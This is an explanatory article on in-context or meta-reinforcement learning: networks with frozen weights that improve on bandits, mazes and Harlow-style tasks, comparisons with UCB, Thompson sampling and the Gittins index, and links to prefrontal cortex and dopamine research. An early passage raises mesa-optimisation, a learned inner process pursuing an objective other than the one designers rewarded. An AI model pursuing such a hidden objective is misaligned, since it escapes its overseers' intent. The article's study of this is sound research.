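# Inner reinforcement learning: how trained agents keep learning with frozen weights, and what this says about mesa-optimisation

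## What does it mean for an agent to learn after its weights are frozen?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts numbers in the network, called weights, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Some agents keep learning after these adjustments stop. After training on many related tasks, they get better at a new one through experience of that task alone, while their weights stay fixed. Researchers call the training of such agents meta-reinforcement learning. Those who work on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, usually call this kind of learning in-context reinforcement learning. A plainer name is frozen-weight learning.

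The simplest example is a network learning to play a slot machine with two arms. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small network at DeepMind on 20,000 such machines, with 100 pulls on each. They then froze its weights by setting the learning rate to zero and gave it 300 new machines. On the first pull of a new machine, the network could only guess. By the fiftieth, it was choosing better than a guess would, although its weights had not changed.

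If training for reward can unintentionally produce a second learner inside a network, it might also produce a process that searches for ways to achieve its own objective, which may differ from the one the designers rewarded. A network with such a process would be a mesa-optimiser. AI safety researchers disagree over whether the slot-machine player is a simple example of one or just a good rule for responding to wins and losses.

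### Weights, activations and rewards

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. The weights are the multipliers on the connections between units. Training sets them, and the network can then run for years without changing them. The activations are the units' values while the network runs, and they change with every input. A network with frozen weights is a fixed function, so its behaviour can change only if what it receives changes, including anything carried over from earlier inputs.

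Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a reward that depends on the environment's current state and the action. The environment then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on that state and action. The process is called Markov because how the agent reached the current state doesn't affect these probabilities. An episode is one run through the environment from a starting state. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, based on what the agent has observed.

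The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy. Later rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Policy evaluation is working out these values for a given policy, and control is finding the policy that yields the most reward. Agents normally approach control by estimating values, because a good estimate shows where the current policy can be improved.

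A bandit problem strips all this down to a single state and a repeated choice among arms whose average payoffs the player does not know. In the simplest version that Wang and colleagues used, each arm pays 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise nothing, and the experimenters drew both probabilities afresh for every machine, anywhere between 0 and 1. The player has to balance exploration (pulling an arm to find out about it) against exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far). Regret measures how well it does so. Write μ(a) for the average payoff of arm a, and aₜ for the arm pulled at time t. The regret over T pulls is then

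R(T) = Σₜ [ μ(best arm) − μ(aₜ) ], summed from t = 1 to T.

Suppose the arms pay off 80% and 30% of the time. A player that picks at random loses 0.25 per pull on average, so its regret after 100 pulls is 25. A player that pulls the poor arm ten times and the good arm ninety times has a regret of 5. Regret that grows more and more slowly is a sign of learning, whatever the mechanism.

The bandit also shows why an agent needs memory. The player sees payouts but not the probabilities behind them, and if it knew the probabilities, it would have nothing left to solve. A problem is partially observable when the agent sees only part of what matters, and the best action then generally depends on the history as well as the latest observation. On the two-armed machine, a perfect player needs only four counts from the history, the wins and losses on each arm, and can ignore the order of the pulls.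 Statisticians call such a summary a set of sufficient statistics.

### Where a frozen network keeps what it has found out

A recurrent network processes its inputs one at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to combine the new input with the hidden state from the previous step, producing an output and a new hidden state. The DeepMind bandit player was a recurrent network called a long short-term memory network (LSTM), with 48 hidden units. At every step it received its last action, the reward that followed and the number of the pull. Any information it kept about the current machine had to fit into the activations of those 48 units.

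A transformer works from a record of past steps rather than a running summary. This record, called the context, is the model's input, and at each new step an operation named attention weighs every earlier entry by its relevance to the current computation. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the context starts empty, and the latest state, action and reward are added to the end after each step. Information that a recurrent network would have to keep or discard immediately therefore stays available to a transformer for later use. However, the record grows with every step, and its length is limited by the context window, the longest input the model can take.

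In both designs the weights determine how past experience affects the next action, and the experience itself sits somewhere else.

### The formal setting

Wang and colleagues give the setting in a form that later work has largely kept. There is a distribution D over tasks, each an MDP. At the start of an episode the experimenter draws a task from D and resets the agent's hidden state. The agent then acts for a set number of steps, and each action may depend on the whole history of the episode so far:

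Hₜ = (x₀, a₀, r₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where x stands for observations, a for actions and r for rewards. The training algorithm, the outer learner, adjusts the weights so as to maximise the sum of rewards over all steps of all episodes. Early, clumsy pulls count towards that sum just as later ones do, so the pressure is towards networks that find the good arm quickly. After training the weights stay fixed, and the experimenter tests the agent on fresh tasks from D or from a slightly altered version of it. Whatever process in the running network improves its play within a task is the inner learner.

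The word "episode" can mislead here, because it doesn't always cover an agent's whole time on a task. For the bandit player, an episode is its entire stay with one machine, but in much of the later work an agent plays the same maze or game several times. Moeini and colleagues therefore allow the context to span many episodes of one task. The memory has to be empty when the task changes, but it can carry over when the agent returns to the start.

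Freezing an agent's weights fixes its map from histories to actions. This doesn't rule out learning, because any hand-written learning algorithm has a fixed map too. The code of a bandit algorithm, for example, is identical at the first pull and the fiftieth, and only its tallies change. Moeini and colleagues note that a history-dependent policy functions as a reinforcement learning algorithm, because both take in the complete history and return an action. The same behaviour can therefore be described as running a learning algorithm or as following a fixed policy over histories. Choosing between these descriptions requires further evidence, such as how the network handles tasks unlike those it trained on, or what information its activations hold.

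### What a frozen-weight test has to control for

The most obvious requirement is that the weights do not change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents in changing environments, includes this in its definition, which requires all adaptation to happen through the context. The survey adds that conditioning on a prompt is not enough, because the context must also contain evidence the agent can use to change its later decisions in a way that suits the task. A language model that answers differently because someone told it to be brief has not learned in this sense.

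The tasks must also be new, since otherwise the network may only be recalling old answers. In a second experiment of the 2016 paper, the network had to discover which of two pictures carried a reward, and the test pictures came from a set of 1,000 that it had never seen in training. In the bandit experiments, an exact repeat was practically impossible when both reward probabilities were drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1. Some other versions, though, had only two possible machines, one where the first arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the second 25%, and one where these were reversed. The network had met both thousands of times, so to play well it only had to recognise which one it was facing, which is called task location. A harsher test uses tasks that contradict the training. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*,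 point to an experiment in which the best arms at test were the opposite of those in training. Agents with frozen weights still improved as their context grew, which memory of the training tasks cannot explain.

The agent's memory has to be cleared at the start of each task. Otherwise, an apparent gain might come from information left over from the previous machine, and there would be no common starting point for measuring improvement.

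Finally, in a comparison run, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs and left everything else in place. Its play fell to chance on every bandit task, which shows that its improvement over an episode came from the payouts. The network still received the number of the pull, so it could in principle have changed its behaviour on a schedule that happened to work well on average, but without the reward it did no better than chance.

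Selection can also make reported results look better than an agent's typical performance. The 2016 bandit results are averages over the five best of 100 training configurations. Those five were chosen on one half of the 300 test episodes and scored on the other half, which avoids the bias of choosing and scoring on the same data, but the averages still describe the best runs rather than a typical one.

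### Weight updates at test time, and agents that keep notes

Test-time training, in which a system keeps changing its weights while in use, can look similar from outside to learning with frozen weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave a language model with nine billion weights streams of related tasks, 109 in all across four environments, such as bug reports for a single code repository and faulty queries to a single database. With nothing carried over between tasks, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Adding transcripts of its earlier attempts to its context, with the weights frozen, raised this to 49.4% under the best of four ways of choosing the transcripts. When they also trained a small add-on set of weights by reinforcement learning during the stream, success reached 51.6%. Only the first gain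 came from frozen-weight learning, and it was much larger than the second, at least for this model and these tasks.

The same experiment departs from the formal setting in one respect. It deliberately keeps the transcripts in the context from one task to the next, to test whether experience of a repository helps with the next bug in it. The model learns about the environment, and each bug is roughly equivalent to a single pull for the bandit player.

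Some language agents write notes to themselves. After an attempt, the agent records a reflection, a useful fact or a procedure that worked, and surrounding software stores the note and puts it back into the context later. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) correctly groups these systems with in-context learning, since their weights do not change. But part of the learning process is outside the network, because programmers decided that the agent would keep notes, and often when to write them and how to retrieve them. Run and Ding treat such agents as bridge cases, and count them only where the stored experience feeds back into later decisions in a repeated environment, which excludes a chatbot that remembers a user's name. Agents that have only their activations or a raw record of what happened give cleaner evidence of what training has built inside a network.

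### Precursors in supervised learning

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning and began in supervised learning, where a network sees examples together with the right answers. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate algorithms that learn by changing weights. They demonstrated this by converting a network that learned by backpropagation, the standard method of computing weight changes from errors, into one whose weights never changed.

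Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, show how to convert a single connection's weight into an activation. They start with an ordinary weight and a rule that computes its new value from its old value, the input, the output and the error. They replace the rule with a small recurrent network that computes the same thing, so the weight's old value now circulates as a signal in that network's loop. They then replace the connection with a unit that multiplies the input by this signal. The remaining weights encode the rule for changing the signal.

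A frozen network can therefore learn if someone designs its connections to make it learn. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, turned this into a design method and likened the signals in the loops to short-term memory. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, replaced design with training. They reasoned that any recurrent network with random weights is already a very bad learning machine, and that ordinary training might improve it. They presented long sequences of examples, each sequence from a different mathematical function, and penalised the network for every wrong prediction. With each new input, the network received the correct answer to the previous one, but not the current answer, which it could have simply copied to its output.

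This worked with an LSTM. On quadratic functions of two variables with six random coefficients, the trained network needed about 35 examples to learn a new function. On simple logical functions it needed about six. The error jumped each time the function changed and fell again within a few examples. Older recurrent designs failed even on the logical functions. In 2001, Younger and colleagues attributed the LSTM's success to its memory cells, which can hold a value over many steps, and to the gates that control when new information enters them.

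They also examined the networks' internals and found that the mechanism depended on the family of functions. The network trained on the sixteen logical functions of two inputs numbered them with a four-digit binary code across four units. It learned a "new" function by identifying which of the sixteen it was, which is a nearly pure case of task location. A network trained on a continuous family with three parameters kept three continuous values in its memory cells. The one trained on quadratics also stored continuous values, and it produced a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen. The researchers believed that the network used this signal to give early errors more influence and so learn faster, but that is a guess based on the signal's shape. Much the same procedure therefore produced a list of known answers in one network and something closer to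 parameter estimation in the other two.

Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin (2002) reviewed this work in *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN* and argued that such adaptation is a natural consequence of prior training. In all of this work, however, the network received the correct answer one step late. Wang and colleagues kept this arrangement but replaced the delayed answer with the network's last action and its reward. The network then gets no information about the arm it did not pull, so it must also choose actions for the information they provide.

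## What did the first frozen-weight experiments show?

Wang and colleagues compared their trained network with UCB, Thompson sampling and the Gittins index. People had designed these algorithms to balance exploration and exploitation, a problem statisticians had studied since 1933.

### The hand-written rivals

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, gives every arm a score: its average payoff so far plus a bonus, which is larger for arms the player has tried less. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, a parallel study from Berkeley and OpenAI, use this version for arm i before pull t:

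score(i) = m(i) + c √(2 ln t / n(i))

Here m(i) is the arm's average payoff so far, n(i) is the number of times the player has pulled it, and c is a constant the user picks. The player pulls the arm with the highest score. Suppose that after ten pulls, arm A has paid out on six of its eight pulls and arm B on one of its two. With c = 1, the scores for the eleventh pull are about 1.52 for A and 2.05 for B. UCB therefore pulls B, although A has the better record, because two pulls are weak evidence about B.

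Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of the bonus UCB uses. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payoff rate, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the same example, if every payoff rate was equally likely at the start, B gets the higher draw about 24% of the time. As evidence builds up, the distributions narrow and the worse arm gets the higher draw less often.

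The Gittins index gives each arm a score. Suppose the player can abandon an arm at any time for a machine that gives a fixed, known reward on every pull. The arm's index is the fixed reward at which the player would be indifferent between the arm and the machine. An arm with few pulls has an index well above its average payoff, because it may turn out to be excellent and the player can leave if it doesn't. The player works out each arm's index separately and pulls the arm with the highest. As Duan and colleagues state, this strategy is optimal when play goes on forever and later rewards are discounted. Wang and colleagues call it optimal for a fixed number of pulls, but the result doesn't cover that case. Over 100 pulls, the index is a very strong benchmark, though another strategy could do slightly better.

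### Two arms

The frozen network with 48 LSTM units had lower regret over 100 pulls than UCB and Thompson sampling, and higher regret than the Gittins index. Nobody had given it any of these formulas. Its outer learner was advantage actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which the network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. The algorithm changes the weights to make an action more likely if it leads to more reward than estimated, and less likely if it leads to less. Early in training, the algorithm also added a bonus for random choices. The bonus shrank to zero by the end, so the network would keep exploring only if that increased its reward.

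*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), a follow-up paper by Wang and Kurth-Nelson, shows individual games of this kind. The network tried both arms at first and then settled on the better one. It took longer to settle when the arms gave rewards 60% and 40% of the time than when they gave them 75% and 25% of the time, which is sensible because similar arms are harder to tell apart. The network could not do any of this without the reward input.

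Beating UCB over 100 pulls is less impressive than it sounds. Duan and colleagues point out that most published bandit algorithms aim for low regret in the very long run, which leaves some room to outperform them in short games. The network also practised on 20,000 machines from the same distribution as the test machines, and the published curve covers only the best five of 100 training configurations. The result does establish that ordinary reward training can produce a bandit player comparable to expert-designed algorithms without anyone specifying how it should explore.

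### Training on related arms

Wang and colleagues then changed the machines so that the two payoff rates always added to 100%. If one arm pays 70% of the time, the other pays 30%, so every pull gives information about both. Standard UCB and Thompson sampling don't use this link. When tested on linked arms, networks that had trained on them did about as well as the Gittins index and better than a network that had trained on independent arms.

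On independent arms, however, the networks trained on linked arms did worse than the network trained on independent ones, because they had learned to rely on a link that was no longer there. Suppose the first arm seems to pay 60% of the time. If the arms are linked, the other must pay 40% of the time, so there is no reason to try it. But if they are independent, the other might pay 90% of the time, and a player that relies on the link may never find out.

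Some networks transferred well between different linked machines. Those trained only on machines whose arms paid out 25% and 75% of the time also did well when the rates could be any pair that added up to 100%. On the hardest machines, which paid 40% and 60%, they equalled or slightly beat networks trained on those machines. However, the best strategy in all of these games is to give an arm a point whenever it wins or the other arm loses, and to pull the arm with more points. A network that learns this rule on one version can use it unchanged on the rest. Networks trained on the hardest version transferred poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that these networks may have relied too heavily on prior knowledge because the original problem was so difficult.

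### Paying for information

On linked arms, a player can always pull the arm that looks best and still learn everything it needs. This was not possible in the next experiment, which had eleven arms with fixed payouts and gave the player five pulls. Of the first ten arms, nine paid 1 and one, the target, paid 5. The target's position changed at random from game to game. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed the target's position, so 0.2 meant arm 2 and 0.7 meant arm 7. This arm is the worst first pull for immediate reward, because it pays 0.55 on average, while each of the others averages (9 × 1 + 5) / 10 = 1.4.

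The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the target four times, which earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average. A player that tries the other arms one by one, and stays with the target if it finds it, earns an average of 11. Thompson sampling used this second strategy, even though the researchers gave it the true odds. Each of its random draws is in effect a guess about where the target is, and it pulls the arm with the highest reward under that guess, which is never the eleventh. UCB did even worse because it tries every arm once before repeating any, and the game ends before it has tried them all.

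So reward training can produce an agent that accepts a loss now for information it will use later, rather than just repeating whatever has been rewarded. But the eleventh arm was the informative one in every game, so the network could have played this way with only a fixed opening move and a table matching ten possible payouts to ten arms. It did not need to work out what the information was worth, because that was the same in every game it had played.

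### Payoffs that change during the game

In the other bandit experiments, the payoff rates stayed the same throughout a game. In the "restless" version they changed, slowly in some games and quickly in others, and only the payouts revealed which kind of game it was. A player should discard old evidence sooner when things change quickly. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, from research on animal conditioning, makes this trade-off explicit. It keeps an estimate V of an arm's value and, after each reward r, moves it part of the way towards what just happened:

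V ← V + α (r − V)

The fraction α is the learning rate. A single win raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.75 when α = 0.5, but only to 0.55 when α = 0.1.

The frozen network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla-Wagner player with the best fixed learning rate, 0.5. To see whether the network was adjusting its own learning rate, Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to its choices in blocks of ten games. The fit was better when the learning rate could differ between blocks, and the fitted rate was higher in the fast-changing games. They found no such improvement when they ran the same analysis on a player with a fixed learning rate, so the method alone wasn't producing the effect. The fit improved again when they allowed for some unexplained choices, which suggests the network was not running exactly this rule.

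This is the hardest of the 2016 bandit results to explain as simple recognition of a known machine, because the network had to track a changing quantity and also judge how fast it was changing. But α summarises the network's behaviour, and nobody had yet looked for anything corresponding to it in the activations.

### Harlow's monkeys, and a maze

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. The same object hid the food for several trials, while the left and right positions changed at random. Then Harlow brought in two new objects. At first the monkeys took many trials to learn which object in each pair hid the food. After practising on many pairs, they needed only one trial, and they chose correctly from the second trial on even when their first choice was wrong.

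Wang and colleagues turned this into a task on a simulated screen. The agent received raw pixels and had to rotate its view, first to a cross in the centre and then to one of two photographs. The correct photograph gave a reward of 1 and the wrong one a penalty of 1. Each pair was used for up to ten trials. When tested with frozen weights on photographs it had never seen, a successful network chose at random on the first trial and correctly on every later one.

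Many networks never reached the maximum score. The researchers compared a single LSTM with a stack in which one LSTM feeds into another. They repeated training from 100 random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and other chance events in a run. With the best settings, 43% of the stacked networks reached the maximum score, against 26% of the single ones. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson repeated the task in 2018, 14 of 50 networks succeeded, or 28%. The agent also had to process the images and keep facing the screen, so not every failure was a failure to learn how to learn. Even among the networks that eventually succeeded, the slowest took sixteen times as long as the fastest to learn these initial skills.

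In the 2018 paper, the researchers checked what the networks had learned by replacing the unrewarded photograph with a new one on every trial. The network did just as well, but an agent could pass this check by always choosing the picture it has seen before. The 2016 paper mentions a harder version without this shortcut. One photograph came back on every trial alongside a new one, and was randomly either the one to choose or the one to avoid. The same kind of network solved this too, so it must have remembered whether the photograph was rewarded, as well as having seen it.

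The last experiment in the 2016 paper came from a separate DeepMind project on navigation. An agent explored a maze with a fixed layout and a goal in one of four alcoves, which changed from episode to episode. It took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on each return. A network without memory showed no such improvement. The project's researchers had not described this as meta-reinforcement learning, but it fits the definition, and nobody had set out to produce it. (The paper also covers the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to look for planning.)

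### RL²: the same idea on less structured problems

Duan and colleagues arrived at the same method independently and at almost the same time. They called it RL² because it uses reinforcement learning to learn a reinforcement learning algorithm. Their network had 256 gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Besides its last action and reward, it received a signal marking the end of each episode. Its hidden state carried over between episodes of the same task, and the outer learner maximised total reward across those episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that this objective leads to exploration without explicitly rewarding it, because the sooner the agent explores, the more reward it can collect in the remaining episodes.

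Duan and colleagues chose problems with very little hidden structure for a network to exploit, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly looked for such structure. In Duan and colleagues' bandits, each arm's payoff rate was independent of the others and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The table gives the total reward, averaged over 1,000 machines, for five of their nine settings.

| Arms | Pulls | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
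|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 or 100 pulls, RL² equalled or beat UCB in all six settings, although the researchers had tuned UCB's constant for each one. With 500 pulls, it scored lower than UCB in all three settings. RL² could score higher than the Gittins index in some settings because the games were finite and the researchers had to approximate the index. In the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL²'s score was about 88% of the way from that of random play to that of the Gittins index.

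To find out what was holding the network back, they then trained the same design by supervised learning to copy the Gittins player's choices. The copy did as well as the Gittins player. The network could therefore hold a better bandit algorithm than the one reward training had found, and the weak point was the outer learner. An inner learner's limits may come from how it was trained rather than from its architecture.

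The second set of problems had states as well as actions. Each task was a random MDP with ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps, and the agent was not given the rewards or the transitions. Over 10 episodes RL² earned a reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of six hand-written algorithms. Over 100 episodes it earned 1,913.7, against 1,973.9 for the best rival, a version of Thompson sampling that favours optimistic guesses. RL² fell behind somewhere between 50 and 75 episodes. Duan and colleagues think that RL² did well over few episodes because it stopped exploring sooner. Ten episodes give the agent only 100 steps to learn about 50 combinations of state and action, which is too few for a careful estimate, and an agent trained for exactly that many episodes can learn not to attempt one. Over more episodes, the outer learner has to connect early exploration with rewards that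 come hundreds of steps later.

Finally, they put the agent into mazes that it saw only through a simulated camera. They trained it on 1,000 combinations of layout and target position, with two episodes in each, and tested it on 1,000 others. In small mazes, successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and the second run was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. In larger mazes, which it had not seen in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8, and the second run was no longer than the first in 71.4% of mazes.

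The agent had trained on two episodes, and it didn't improve after the second. When the researchers let it continue for five, the number of steps it took in the small mazes rose slightly again, to 43.9 by the fifth. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again. A hand-written search algorithm would keep its map for as long as it ran, but training had never rewarded the inner learner for keeping one past the second episode. These figures also come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly with the starting weights.

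### A second learner in the prefrontal cortex?

Brains also hold information in both the strength of their connections and their ongoing activity. Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed in 2018 that brains use the two in the same way as these networks.

In the standard account of reward learning in the brain, dopamine neurons signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. This signal changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, so that successful actions become more likely. But recordings had shown that the activity of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also reflects recent actions, recent rewards and the current value of each option. This looked like a second complete reinforcement learning algorithm, and it was not obvious why a brain would need two.

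Wang and Kurth-Nelson argue that dopamine slowly adjusts the synapses of the prefrontal cortex over many tasks, and that the trained cortex can then learn a new task quickly through its activity alone. They assume that the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions connected to it work as a recurrent network, that dopamine trains this network by trial and error, and that animals face a series of related tasks. Each assumption already had support. The new claim was that together they are enough to produce a second learning system in the prefrontal network.

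To test this claim, the researchers trained LSTMs on tasks from published studies of people and animals, froze the weights, and compared the networks' results with the originals. In one task, taken from work with monkeys, a target became more likely to give a reward the longer a monkey went without choosing it. The network divided its choices between the targets much as the monkeys had. Its units carried information about the last action, the last reward and the value of the options, all of which earlier researchers had found in prefrontal neurons.

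A follow-up to the restless bandits used a two-armed game that alternated between stable and volatile periods. People who had played it learned faster in the volatile periods, and so did the network after 40,000 training games. This time the researchers also examined the network's units, and the activity of 37% of them (about 18 of 48) varied reliably with whether the payoffs were currently stable or volatile. So the network did represent the volatility that ought to set its learning rate. This is a correlation, however, and the researchers did not test how silencing those units would affect the learning rate.

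The learning rates inferred from the network's choices were orders of magnitude higher than the outer learner's rate of 0.00005. The paper presents this as a concrete sign that the two learners differ. The comparison is loose, because the outer rate scales changes to the weights, while the inner rate is the fraction of the way a value estimate moves toward each new reward. The number of games each learner needed is better evidence of the difference. The outer learner took tens of thousands of games to shape the network, which then adapted within a single game.

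Another simulation reproduced a puzzling dopamine result from an experiment with monkeys. A target on one side of a screen gave juice and a target on the other side gave none, and from time to time the two swapped roles. Once a monkey had seen that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other target, before the monkey had tried it again. A simple learner that stores a separate value for each target would not do this. The network's prediction errors showed the same pattern, because the expected reward used to calculate them comes from the trained network, whose activations already reflect the rule that the targets swap together.

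The most radical proposal was that dopamine, as well as changing synapses, might carry information about recent rewards to the prefrontal cortex, much as the reward input does in the artificial networks. Researchers had previously shifted rats' preference between two levers by blocking or triggering dopamine activity at the moment of reward. Wang and Kurth-Nelson reproduced this effect by altering the prediction error that their network received as an input, while its weights stayed frozen. A change in activity was therefore enough to shift the preference in the simulation, whereas the shift in rats is usually attributed to dopamine changing the synapses.

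All of this evidence comes from simulations, and the researchers aimed for qualitative agreement with the animal data, not a detailed fit. A match shows that the proposed arrangement could produce the behaviour, but experiments on animals would be needed to test whether brains actually have it.

### Tests in mice

The theory implies that blocking changes to synapses should stop an animal from learning how to learn, but not stop a trained animal from adapting. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues tested this in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Mice licked a spout on the left or right for water. One side was more likely to be loaded with a reward, and the better side switched every 60 to 80 trials. Over about 30 daily sessions, normal mice got better at following the switches.

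In one group, the researchers used light to block an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen. These mice learned the task more slowly and made less use of recent rewards. The researchers found no effect when they blocked the enzyme in mice that were already experts. But when they briefly silenced the area's activity in other expert mice, the influence of past rewards on choice largely disappeared. Mice thus seem to need synaptic strengthening in this area to acquire the skill but not to use it, though using it does require the area's activity. This is what we would expect if the inner learner is in the activations.

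The synapse experiments used only five mice per group, and the treatment leaves some other kinds of synaptic change untouched. Hattori and colleagues also suggest that the evaluation of behaviour that the outer learner needs may happen elsewhere in the brain. They did not manipulate dopamine, so their result supports the split between slow learning in synapses and fast learning in neural activity, but does not show what does the training. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence for the role of neural activity, although it did not probe synapses directly.

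Evidence on dopamine's role has supported the original theory less well. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained mice on a version of the two-step task in which the better of two reward ports changed from time to time. Rewards strongly influenced the mice's next choice and produced large dopamine signals. Yet stimulating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome did not change the next choice. The stimulation was strong enough to affect behaviour, since the same pulses made mice more likely to repeat a choice when delivered straight after it.

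This is hard to reconcile with dopamine's proposed second role. If the prefrontal cortex learned about rewards from dopamine, a false dopamine signal at the outcome should have misled it, as it did in the 2018 simulation. The rest of the theory can still hold, because Wang and Kurth-Nelson allowed that other signals, such as the taste of juice, might provide that information instead.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose a change to the outer learner. In their model, a recurrent network represents the cortex and learns only to predict what the animal will observe next. A separate network represents the basal ganglia, deeper structures involved in choosing actions, and learns from reward which action to take given the cortex's activity. When the researchers simulated stimulation as a change to the second network's weights, the model reproduced what they had seen in the mice at both moments.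 With all weights frozen, the model still adapted from trial to trial as the good port changed, through the activations of the recurrent network, which had never trained on reward.

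## Why does ordinary training produce a second learner?

The outer learner in these experiments only adjusted the networks' weights to earn more reward, but a second learner appeared that could learn within a game, though nobody had programmed it. Matthew Botvinick, who worked on the DeepMind experiments and directed the company's neuroscience research, described the discovery in *Matt Botvinick* (2020), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (Scholl, 2020) summarises his account as three conditions: the system has memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights, and the training data are a series of similar tasks. Botvinick spoke of the second algorithm emerging "out of thin air" and presented this as inevitable once all three conditions hold.

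The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found nothing mysterious in this. In a comment on Scholl's post, he called it extremely basic reinforcement learning theory. In a partially observable problem, the best policy has to depend on the history, and a policy that makes good use of history is one that learns. (Whether such a predictable result can be evidence of mesa-optimisation is a separate dispute.)

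### A hidden task makes history useful

The bandit player never sees the payoff rates, so training must produce one rule for all machines. That rule can suit a particular machine only if each action depends on what has already happened on that machine.

A game with two arms and two pulls shows this. The safe arm always pays 0.55. The unknown arm pays either 1 or nothing, and its chance of paying 1 is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A player who ignores the payouts should pull the safe arm twice, which earns 1.10. Pulling each arm once earns 1.05 on average, and pulling the unknown arm twice earns 1.00 on average.

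A player who pays attention can do better with this rule:

| What has happened so far | Next pull |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Unknown arm |
| The unknown arm paid out | Unknown arm |
| The unknown arm paid nothing | Safe arm |

The first pull earns 0.5 on average. Half the time it pays out, and the average payoff rate of the machines that pay out is 2/3, because generous machines produce more of the wins. Otherwise, the average rate is 1/3, and the player does better to take the safe 0.55. The expected total is

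0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.275 = 1.108.

The rule gains very little over playing safe, but it behaves like a learner even though nothing in the table changes during the game. It tries an option, repeats it if it works, and gets a higher average reward on the second pull (0.608) than on the first.

An outer learner can find this table without any built-in probability theory. Suppose the network plays 6,000 games and starts each with the unknown arm. The first pull pays out in about 3,000 of them, and if the network then stays with that arm, it wins again in about 2,000. If it stays after a loss, it wins in only about 1,000 of the other 3,000. The outer learner strengthens whichever action earned more on average in each situation.

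Longer games make exploration more valuable. With one pull left, the player should take the safe arm if it pays more than 0.5. This break-even point rises to about 0.556 with two pulls left and about 0.591 with three. For endless play with discounting, it is the Gittins index.

Botvinick's conditions therefore seem natural. Memory gives the network access to the history, a varied series of tasks makes that history useful, and training rewards the network for using it. Reinforcement learning is not essential, since Hochreiter and colleagues got the same effect in 2001 by penalising wrong predictions. But the training objective does need to count performance while the network is still finding out about its task.

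### Training on sampled tasks approximates Bayesian inference

Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind turned this into a general theory. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), they argue that training on sampled tasks pushes a network with memory towards the Bayes-optimal strategy. Bayesian reasoning starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible task, and updates it with every observation to get a posterior. A strategy is Bayes-optimal if no other does better on average, given that prior and what the agent can observe.

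The argument is easiest to follow for prediction. Write θ for the hidden task, P(θ) for its prior probability, τ for a sequence of observations and π for the network's strategy. A loss ℓ measures how badly the strategy predicted the sequence. Training tries to minimise

expected loss = Σ over θ of P(θ) × [ Σ over τ of P(τ | θ) × ℓ(π; τ) ].

No computer could compute this sum for a complicated family of tasks, so the outer learner estimates it by sampling. It draws a task, resets the network's memory, lets the task generate a sequence and scores the network's predictions. Then it adjusts the weights and draws another task. The hidden θ helps generate the sequence, but neither the score nor the network's input includes it. The network therefore has to predict as well as it can across all the tasks that could have produced what it has seen.

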